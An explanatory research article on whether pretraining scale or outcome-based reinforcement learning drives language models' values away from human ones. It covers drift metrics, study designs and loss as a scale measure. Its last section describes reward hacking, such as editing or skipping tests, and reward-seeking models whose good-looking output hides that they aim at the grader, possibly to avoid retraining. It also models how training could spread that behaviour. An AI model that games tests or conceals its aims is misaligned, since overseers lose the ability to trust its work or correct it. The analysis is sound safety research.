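# Pretraining Scale and Reasoning Training as Causes of Value Drift in Language Models

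## How models are trained, and what drift from human values means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the network to imitate a vast amount of mostly human writing. In later stages, they train it to act as an assistant. Since late 2024, many developers have added a further stage in which the model attempts mathematics problems, programming tasks and other exercises with checkable answers, and a program rewards it when the answer is right. Models trained this way, or trained to copy the output of one that was, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and are called reasoning models.

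Researchers have given all of these models moral dilemmas, gambles and survey questions, and the models' answers often differ from people's. The models have also changed in two ways at about the same time. They have more parameters and learn from more text, and developers have trained them more heavily to give correct answers. Either change might move a model's values away from human ones. Pretraining and reasoning training have different objectives, which gives some reason to expect them to affect values differently.

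### Pretraining

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model guesses each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of $T$ tokens, training tries to make this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, everything before it is $y_{<t}$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives the token that came next. The loss on a token is almost 0 when this probability is close to 1, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

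Pretraining trains a model to match human behaviour directly, by predicting what people write. Suppose that people who write "lying to protect a friend is" continue with "fine" 70% of the time and "wrong" 30% of the time. A model that gives those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 1.39 for a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces people's disagreement in its actual proportions.

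A base model, the product of pretraining alone, reproduces disagreement in text, which may not match disagreement among people. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that word prediction favours the most common patterns of usage. The text is also no longer all human. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The company did not deliberately add synthetic text, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. For the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the last part of base-model training. Recent base models therefore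 reflect a somewhat contaminated sample of human writing, which weakens any comparison that treats them as the "human" starting point.

Pretraining scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, both pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so the two differ mostly in parameter count. In many comparisons between model families, all three differ.

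### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization

A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give it example requests with good responses and train it to reproduce the responses. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, write the objective as the same sum of log-probabilities as in pretraining, now taken over the tokens of the response and conditional on the request.

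Increasingly they are not a person's words. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.3 million examples whose reasoning came from other models, among them QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then filtered out, along with broken or repetitive examples, reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values" to excess. Evidently a team that wanted mathematics and coding skill thought it might get some politics along with it. (Copying another model's reasoning in this way is called distillation, and it is a nuisance for anyone who wants to know what reinforcement learning did on its own.)

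Preference optimization usually comes next. In its classic form, people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model is trained to predict which one they would pick, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Both methods use people's judgments of written responses, which can differ from how those people behave. For example, someone who pads an expenses claim may still prefer the response that advises against it.

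This stage can also be done without human judges. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek built 66,000 pairs and had its own chat model judge them. The Olmo team took a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as the preferred one and a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the rejected one, without anyone comparing the two. "Preference" in that recipe therefore means roughly "what the more capable model wrote" and doesn't indicate human approval.

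### Outcome-based reinforcement learning

The remaining stage replaces the verdict with a check. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists the usual checkers: a program that compares answers, a set of rules, or tests that run the model's code. Most of the literature calls the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its textbook objective, which training tries to make large, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

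In this formula, $x$ is a problem from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is a complete response that the model samples, including its reasoning and final answer. The reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so the first term is the model's success rate.

The second term is the penalty for moving away from where the model started. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model: usually the pretrained model, according to Cho and colleagues, or else a supervised fine-tuned one, which is the example in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

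$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to responses that were unlikely under the old one. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this difference.

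A problem printed in *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates the procedure. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, where $a > 1$. The correct answer is $(\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)/2$. Squaring twice gives an equation with four real roots that add up to zero, but only one of them solves the original equation, so a solver who forgets to test the roots will answer 0.

While training R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each problem. Say that four of them end in the right answer and twelve in 0 or something else. The checker gives the four a reward of 1 and the twelve a reward of 0. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then turns each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

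$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. The update makes the correct attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable, with a cap on how much any one update can change. After enough such problems, more of the model's attempts will include a step that tests the roots. If all 16 attempts had succeeded, or all had failed, the comparison would have provided nothing to learn from, and Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups.

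The +1.73 applies to the whole response. *F-GRPO* (2026) says that "the reward depends only on final correctness". DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but that concerns only layout. If a correct attempt contains a callous aside, training makes the aside more probable along with the algebra, even though nothing in the objective scores it. However, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so training on average neither encourages nor discourages a habit that appears equally often in correct and failed attempts. Much of the disagreement about values is over whether they also appear equally often in both, or whether some of them correlate with getting the right answer.

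Features of the text that aren't scored can also change during training. As R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the model abruptly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. To discourage this mixing when it trained R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. These habits aren't values, but they show that the checker has little control over anything besides the answer.

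In theory, the penalty term should help hold the rest of the model's behavior in place, and one can derive which policy the objective converges to for a given $\beta$. In practice, the penalty is often weak. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and training leads the new model to produce only those successful responses, in their old proportions. The divergence is then $\log 1000$, or 6.9, so the penalty is only 0.007, while the reward rises by almost 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, over a run of 10,400 steps, so the penalty stopped measuring divergence from the original model. The Olmo team dropped the penalty and described this as common practice. Anyone whose argument relies on the penalty needs to specify which training recipe they mean.

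R1-Zero is unusually informative because it went straight from the base model to outcome-based training. Finished models are trained in more complicated ways. R1 had supervised fine-tuning before and between two rounds of reinforcement learning, and the last 400 steps of the second round included reward models for helpfulness and safety. About a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning are general chat, where another language model grades the responses for quality. Both R1 and Olmo 3 were therefore scored on something like values, though only for part of the run.

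### Drift, and the meanings of "humanlike"

Value drift is a change in the values a model expresses or acts on, between two points in training or between two comparable models. The term comes from *Value Drifts* (2025), in which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues measure changes in expressed values. They ask a model 550 questions on 11 topics at successive points in its training, sample five responses to each, and have GPT-4o classify every response as supporting, neutral or opposed. Drift is the change in the average probability of a stance between two of those points. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3 base model separately on two datasets, neither of which was designed to teach views on immigration. With WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of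 instructions, that probability changed by only 0.01, while the probability of a supporting stance rose by 0.15.

These numbers alone don't show whether a model moved toward or away from human values. A rise of 0.38 in neutrality moves a model away from human values only if people are less neutral than the model has become, and "closer to people" has at least three meanings.

Alignment with human values can mean matching the spread of human responses. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) measures this by putting each dilemma to the model as many times as people judged it, then taking the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model responses that call the act acceptable. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of dilemmas about allocating organs, gives a decent reason to expect a single model to vary as a population does, which is that when many people query one system,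 they collectively receive its distribution of responses. The human sample in such comparisons can be small. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares 20 model responses per scenario with the choices of ten annotators, and with ten people an even split has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

Sharing human values can also mean matching average human moral preferences, in the sense of choosing what most people favour. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave models dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that they broadly shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer. However, the models leaned toward more uncompromising decisions than people, so they matched the average human preference but not the spread.

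A model can also be humanlike by sharing human errors. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) test how well models predict what individual participants did in psychology experiments, including their mistakes. Their score reflects the spread of responses as well as error, so an overconfident model does badly on erratic participants. They rightly distinguish this kind of resemblance from compliance with human preferences and values. A model that stops falling for a trick question has become less like people, but hardly anyone would say that its values had got worse.

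Training can bring a model closer to average human preferences while moving it further from the spread of human answers. In a dilemma called Loop, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker whose body stops it before it reaches the five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on average across countries, 72% of participants chose to divert the trolley. Suppose a base model diverts it in 48 of 100 samples, and a reasoning model built on it diverts it every time. The model's most frequent answer now matches the majority's, but the gap between the model's rate of diverting and the human rate has grown from 24 percentage points to 28. In the Footbridge case, where the only way to save the five is to push a large man in front of the trolley, 51%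 of people chose to push him, and the same change in the model would widen the gap from 3 points to 49.

Human error is harder to identify here. Participants endorsed the sacrifice far more often when it required only flipping a switch and the death was a side effect (81%) than when it required pushing someone (51%). Someone who counts only lives will call that difference a bias, while others will call it moral insight. A model that answered both cases the same way would be less humanlike, but people would disagree about whether its values were better.

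Measured drift also depends on which humans the model is compared with. The participants were volunteers on a popular website, and about a third were young, college-educated men. Those in China and Japan endorsed sacrifice much less often than those in the United States, so a single training run can move a model toward one group's judgments and away from another's.

### Honesty, compliance and consistency

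Some of the evidence concerns how models behave more than their moral opinions. Honesty means not asserting what the model treats as false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking a model about a fact neutrally and then again under pressure to misstate it. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is inaccurate but honest. Compliance means doing what one is asked, so it can only be judged if the request is specified. Answering a request for hate speech counts against a model, while keeping to a word limit counts in its favour, and Olmo 3's training directly rewards the second kind of compliance.

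Value consistency means giving compatible value judgements across wordings, samples and related choices. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, use the example of euthanasia. A model that judges it morally acceptable should do so however the question is phrased, though it could coherently give a different answer about whether it should be legal. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Consistency therefore needs to be checked before drift is measured, because an apparent difference in values between two models may only be a difference in how the labels affect their answers.

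When a reasoning model's judgements, choices or honesty are further from people's than an earlier model's, the cause could be the additional parameters and data or the training on right answers. It could also be supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization, which take place between pretraining and reasoning training.

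## Comparisons that can separate scale from reasoning training

Two off-the-shelf models usually differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning. If one gives odder answers to moral dilemmas, any of these differences could be the cause. Four better designs each hold something different fixed.

### Four designs

Developers often train models of several sizes with the same recipe, and comparing them is the obvious way to look for an effect of scale. Anthropic put four Claude models through post-training (all training after pretraining) in the same batch, then ran an automated audit that scores misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. A Chinese news account of the company's figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, ordered from the smallest and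 weakest base model to the largest and strongest. This pattern suggests a benefit of scale, but Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, so it may have done well partly by recognising the audit. Anthropic calls the evidence preliminary.

The same recipe also trains large and small models differently, because they learn from different problems even when the problem set is identical. A model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, and a large model solves some problems that a small one never does.

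Comparing the base, chat and reasoning versions of one model holds pretraining and size fixed. Binz and colleagues did this for the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, measuring each finished model against its own base. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to chat and reasoning variants of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. They also compared models of different sizes, so their study varies both size and reasoning training. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between chat and reasoning models. That seems right, but this training can have more than one stage. Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained to copy other models' reasoning before its reinforcement learning began, so a gap between the two Olmo variants could come from either stage.

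Checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run give the most direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because they share their pretraining and fine-tuning and differ in how many updates came afterwards. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used such checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 to study reward-seeking. Having more than two checkpoints helps, because a change that builds steadily over a run is harder to dismiss as noise than a single before-and-after difference.

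In this design, a late checkpoint may differ from an early one both in its weights and in the length of its reasoning, because responses often get longer during reasoning training. Limiting both checkpoints to the same number of tokens at test time would help. Any long series of updates might also disturb a model's values, whatever the reward was for. A second run on the same problems, with rewards assigned at random, would control for this.

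Switching thinking mode on and off keeps the weights identical. That makes it the most tightly controlled of the four designs, and probably the easiest to misread. It measures the effect of thinking, not of having been trained to think, because reinforcement learning has already changed the weights that produce the answer in both modes. (Comparisons of the "instant" and "thinking" versions of a commercial model belong here only if the company runs both on the same weights, which outsiders usually can't check.)

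### A worked example

Suppose researchers measure how far four models' answers are from human responses, where 0 is a perfect match. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Chat model | Reasoning model | Effect of reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.42 | 0.46 | +0.04 |
| Large | 0.34 | 0.44 | +0.10 |
| Effect of size | −0.08 | −0.02 | Interaction: +0.06 |

Comparing only last year's small chat model with this year's large reasoning model shows the distance from people rising from 0.42 to 0.44. This small net change hides two larger, opposing effects. Increasing the chat model's size reduces the distance by 0.08, and reasoning training increases it by 0.10.

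The interaction is the difference between the two effects of reasoning training:

$$(0.44 - 0.34) - (0.46 - 0.42) = 0.10 - 0.04 = +0.06$$

Reasoning training adds 0.06 more distance in the large model than in the small one. Equivalently, larger size reduces distance by 0.08 among chat models but by only 0.02 among reasoning models. With an interaction this large, reasoning training has no single effect size. The total change from the small chat model to the large reasoning model is +0.02. Going through the small reasoning model splits this into +0.04 from reasoning training and −0.02 from size, while going through the large chat model splits it into +0.10 and −0.08. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they would support quite different conclusions. Averaging them gives +0.07 for reasoning training and −0.05 for size, but these averages describe neither the small models nor the large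 ones.

Interactions are also hard to detect. If each distance has an independent standard error of 0.02, the +0.10 difference has a standard error of about 0.028. The +0.06 interaction has a standard error of 0.04 because it combines the errors of all four measurements. The difference is then clearly distinguishable from zero, but the interaction isn't. A study can therefore be large enough to detect an effect of reasoning training but too small to determine whether that effect is greater in larger models.

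Suppose the large reasoning model scores 0.43 with thinking mode off and 0.44 with it on. A study that compares only these two settings will report an effect of 0.01 and miss the other 0.09 of the gap from the chat model, which is in the weights. A study could also make the opposite mistake and attribute drift to the training when writing out the steps caused it. That would be the case if a chat model told to work step by step drifted just as far as a reasoning model in thinking mode. Testing both models with and without written reasoning separates these cases.

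Distance also doesn't measure the direction in which a model differs from people. A model that condemns too many acts and a model that excuses too many can both be 0.44 from people, so researchers need to examine the answers before concluding that two models have drifted in the same way.

### Putting a number on scale

Comparisons need a more exact measure of scale than "small" and "large", and release date is a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when answering and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Newer models have also often, but not always, been larger. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, estimates that mid-2024 models such as GPT-4o were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4. Binz and colleagues found that the average gap between Qwen chat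 models and their base models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, but this growth can't be attributed to either pretraining or post-training because both change with each new generation.

Companies that keep their weights private rarely publish parameter counts, and outsiders' estimates of training computation can be badly wrong. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. Better algorithms now get more out of each operation, so even the true number would be a weak guide to how good the pretraining was.

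An alternative is to measure how well the base model predicts text. Dividing the pretraining loss by the number of tokens gives the average loss per token, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that this measures prediction and not success at tasks. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a measure that developers could share, and published OpenAI's own record. The proposal was meant to support a safety policy in which developers would agree on limits, based partly on this number, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A study of value drift also needs a measure of pretraining that leaves out reinforcement learning.

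overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the three models gave the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. OpenAI also stated that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so thinking mode shouldn't distort the measure.

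METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that OpenAI's pretraining progress accelerated sharply in 2026. Across 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's private code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little pretraining changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models from before 2026 therefore provide something like a natural experiment for separating the two causes, since reasoning training increased while pretraining hardly changed. In its 2026 models both changed quickly, so comparisons across those models are much harder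 to interpret.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own losses. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, including that it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, with capability scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually sets a minimum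 for its abilities but not a maximum.

According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki's own post acknowledges this objection, naming advances outside pretraining as one of four weaknesses.

Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so scale and reasoning training can go on separate axes. OpenAI's models can fill three of the four cells in the table above, with GPT-4o as the small chat model, GPT-4.5 as the large chat model and o3 as the small reasoning model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base, which fits o3's place in the table. Better pretraining raised capability by 10 points and reasoning training by 22. GPT-5.5 might fill the fourth cell, the large reasoning model, because Mowshowitz puts its loss near GPT-4.5's,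 but it is a later model and much else about its training will have changed.

Loss has problems as a scale axis too. Each company measures it on its own text, so nobody can compare the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models directly. Models also split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Outsiders can avoid both problems with open models by running them all on the same text and correcting for the difference in tokens. Ivanov did this for 19 reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At a fixed base-model loss, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the recent progress in open models wouldn't show up on a loss axis.

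Ivanov's result was similar whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture. This is reassuring for studies of capability but much less so for studies of values, because adding code to the pretraining mix can lower a model's loss on code without improving its predictions of how people argue about euthanasia. A study of values would do better to measure loss on what people said or chose, as Binz and colleagues do to score their models.

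### How much reinforcement learning

Comparisons should also quantify reasoning training, because "reasoning model" covers very different amounts of it. DeepSeek reported about 2.7 million processor-hours for pretraining the base model under R1-Zero and about 101,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which is a little under 4% of the combined total. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post and not a strong source, reports a much higher share for Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. It says Cursor disclosed using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the base model, which would put the share above 50%. Most leading developers don't publish the split for their finished models, so there is no good estimate of what is typical at the end of 2026.

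These shares measure compute, which is only a rough guide to how far training moved the model. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, including some from which the model learns nothing. Still, a gap this wide is a reason to be cautious about generalising. If R1-Zero's values turn out to be close to its base model's, that would be evidence about the effect of a small amount of reinforcement learning, and little evidence about Composer 1.5.

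Some reasoning models get no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek made six smaller models, released under R1's name, by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. Many open reasoning models are distilled this way, and they are attractive test subjects because they take little compute to run. But if a model distilled from R1 has drifted from its base, it may have picked up R1's values along with its reasoning methods, and R1's training included rewards for helpfulness and safety. Comparing distilled models of different sizes measures how well each size copies the same teacher, so it doesn't separate the effects of scale and reasoning training.

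### Base models as a starting point

A comparison with the base model assumes that the base model has had no reasoning training. Recent pretraining data undermines that assumption because it contains reasoning written by models. If that reasoning shifts values, the base model already has part of the shift, and the comparison will probably underestimate the effect of reasoning training.

Base models are also bad at questionnaires. Given a moral dilemma and two options, a base model may continue with a third option, another dilemma or the rest of an exam paper instead of choosing. Forcing it to choose doesn't solve this, because it may favor the letter A regardless of which option A labels.

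Noise of this kind can look like human diversity. In the Footbridge dilemma, where people split almost evenly, a model that answers at random is 1 percentage point from the human rate, far closer than a reasoning model that always pushes the man. This does not show that the base model had human values and training destroyed them. Swapping the order of the options is a simple check, since a model with a real leaning will choose the same action in either order. Random answers are also easier to detect in dilemmas where people mostly agree. In the Loop dilemma, where 72% of people diverted the trolley, the random model is 22 points off.

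Binz and colleagues avoid much of the problem by giving the model a transcript of a psychology experiment instead of asking it questions. The transcript includes what the participant has done so far, and they measure the probability the model assigns to the participant's next response. In one experiment, people pressed E if a string such as "seaplane" was an English word and R if it wasn't. Base models are good at continuing transcripts, so this method might put chat models at an unfair disadvantage, but base models still did better across several prompt formats. A more practical obstacle is that developers don't always release the base model. For the latest Qwen generations, the larger base models aren't available.

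### The best material available

Olmo 3 comes closest to allowing a controlled comparison. The Allen Institute published the training data and code along with the weights, and released checkpoints from the intermediate stages. Researchers can therefore test the model after each stage (pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning) to see where its answers change. They can also test a checkpoint from before the developers added written-out reasoning to the pretraining data. The family has chat and reasoning versions at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the larger chat model came slightly later, as Olmo 3.1), so researchers can fill all four cells of the table with measurements.

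The chat and reasoning versions still differ in their fine-tuning data. Runs that start reinforcement learning directly from a base model remove that difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known example. For the smaller Olmo 3 RL-Zero runs, the institute trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model separately on mathematics, code, instruction following and a mixture. If the mathematics and code runs shift moral judgements in the same way, rewarding right answers is a plausible cause. If only the mixture shifts them, the cause may be its general chat prompts, where the reward doesn't come from a simple check of correctness.

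Models trained this way aren't trained to hold a conversation, so they keep some of the base model's difficulty with questionnaires. R1-Zero also switches languages in the middle of its reasoning, which makes its answers harder to classify. The RL-Zero runs come in only one size, so they can't show whether the effect of reasoning training depends on scale. Even the full Olmo family spans less than a fivefold range in parameters. An effect that appears only in much larger models, or only after reinforcement learning on the scale of Composer 1.5, would not show up in any of this material.

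## The case that outcome rewards pull models away from human values

People who blame reinforcement learning for value drift argue that it favours different things from pretraining. Pretraining favours predicting human text, which is full of promises, blame, gratitude and arguments about who owes what to whom, so a model that predicts it better has to capture more of what people value. Outcome-based reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well. A model that passes its tests gets a reward of 1 whether it did the work or lied to a supervisor. On this view, more pretraining brings a model's values closer to people's, or at least does no harm, while more training on outcomes moves them further away.

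Most of the evidence that outcome rewards pull models away from human values concerns reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader, the automatic process that scores its output, rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, hypothesise that "outcome-based RL is the primary driver of reward-seeking". The claim about pretraining is more of a background assumption, which none of their experiments tests.

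Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as editing the tests instead of fixing the code. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped is hacking, but it may do so by rote, with no concept of a grader. A reward-seeker may behave exactly as intended for as long as its grader rewards what its developers want. Its output then matches that of a model that pursues the developers' goals directly, so the developers can't tell which they have by looking at its work. The definition of reward-seeking leaves open whether the model treats reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

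### The selection argument

According to one argument, reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers through a process similar to natural selection. A model's attempts at a task vary, and in a small share of them the model works out how its answer will be scored. For example, it might consider which cases the tests are likely to include and handle those first. Suppose that such attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others succeed 50% of the time. Each update raises the probability of everything in the successful attempts, so reasoning about the grader becomes slightly more common.

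That much is true of any useful habit, but some habits help with more tasks than others. Knowing that a certain date library counts months from zero helps almost only with tasks that use the library, while guessing what the tests contain helps with tasks involving dates, web servers or spreadsheets. The same weights produce all of these attempts, so reinforcing the guessing in one environment (a task together with its grader) makes it more common in the others too. Training on a thousand environments reinforces the guessing in all of them, but reinforces the fact about months in perhaps two or three.

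*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the basic mechanism in a simulation. A hidden quality score determines the reward for each action, and the experimenters choose how strongly a trait correlates with that score. Over repeated updates with group relative policy optimization, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively. The Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait, closely matched these changes. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread, even if it would have earned a high reward. So reward-seeking can grow only if the starting model reasons about graders at least occasionally. Pretraining presumably teaches it to do so, since people write a great deal about exams, benchmarks and how AI systems are trained.

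Reward-seeking is still not inevitable, because a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training environment without ever representing reward.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the argument into a small mathematical model to find out when reward-seeking should win. It sorts attempts into two kinds, those with reward-seeking reasoning and those without. In a single environment, the expected reward is

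$$J = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

where $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $s_R$ is the average reward of such attempts (the "reward-seeking skill") and $s_L$ is the average reward of the rest (the "local skill"). The difference $s_R - s_L$ is the skill gap. Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid function of an underlying number, $p = \sigma(z)$, $s_R = \sigma(x)$ and $s_L = \sigma(y)$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Following the gradient of $J$ uphill then gives

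$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\, p(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x\, p\, s_R(1-s_R), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\, s_L(1-s_L)$$

The constants $\alpha_x$, $\alpha_y$ and $\alpha_z$, called learnabilities, set how fast each quantity responds to training. In the equation for $z$, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the alternative. In the other two equations, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so the approach that is more common at the start gets most of the practice. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a similar exercise to illustrate this "rich-get-richer" effect and to argue that a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning should be studied in its own right.

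Both skills can reach a 100% success rate, so the equations allow a top score without reward-seeking. If the local skill improves quickly enough, the gap between the two closes and reward-seeking stays at the level it has reached. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts with a higher success rate and the local skill improves slowly, or if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake the local one.

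Adding environments changes the odds. Suppose there are $N$ similar environments, and a fraction $c$ of every push on $z$ in one of them carries over to each of the others. The effective learnability of reward-seeking becomes

$$\alpha_z\,\big(1 + (N-1)c\big)$$

With $c = 0.5$, $\alpha_y$ is 5.5 times its original value for 10 environments and 50.5 times for 100. If local skills don't carry over at all, $\alpha_y$ stays the same however many environments there are.

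One special case has an exact solution. Let reward-seeking attempts always succeed, so that $s_R = 1$. Dividing the equation for $z$ by the one for $y$ leaves $dz/dy = (\alpha_z/\alpha_y)(p/s_L)$, and integrating from the start of training to the end gives

$$\Big[z - e^{-z}\Big]_{\text{start}}^{\text{end}} = \frac{\alpha_z}{\alpha_y}\Big[y - e^{-y}\Big]_{\text{start}}^{\text{end}}$$

Suppose the local skill starts at 50%, the two learnabilities are equal in a single environment, and $c$ is again 0.5. If the model starts out reward-seeking in 1% of attempts, it takes about 36 environments for reward-seeking to reach half of all attempts before the local skill reaches 99%. It takes about 360 environments if the model starts at 0.1%, and about 3,600 if it starts at 0.01%.

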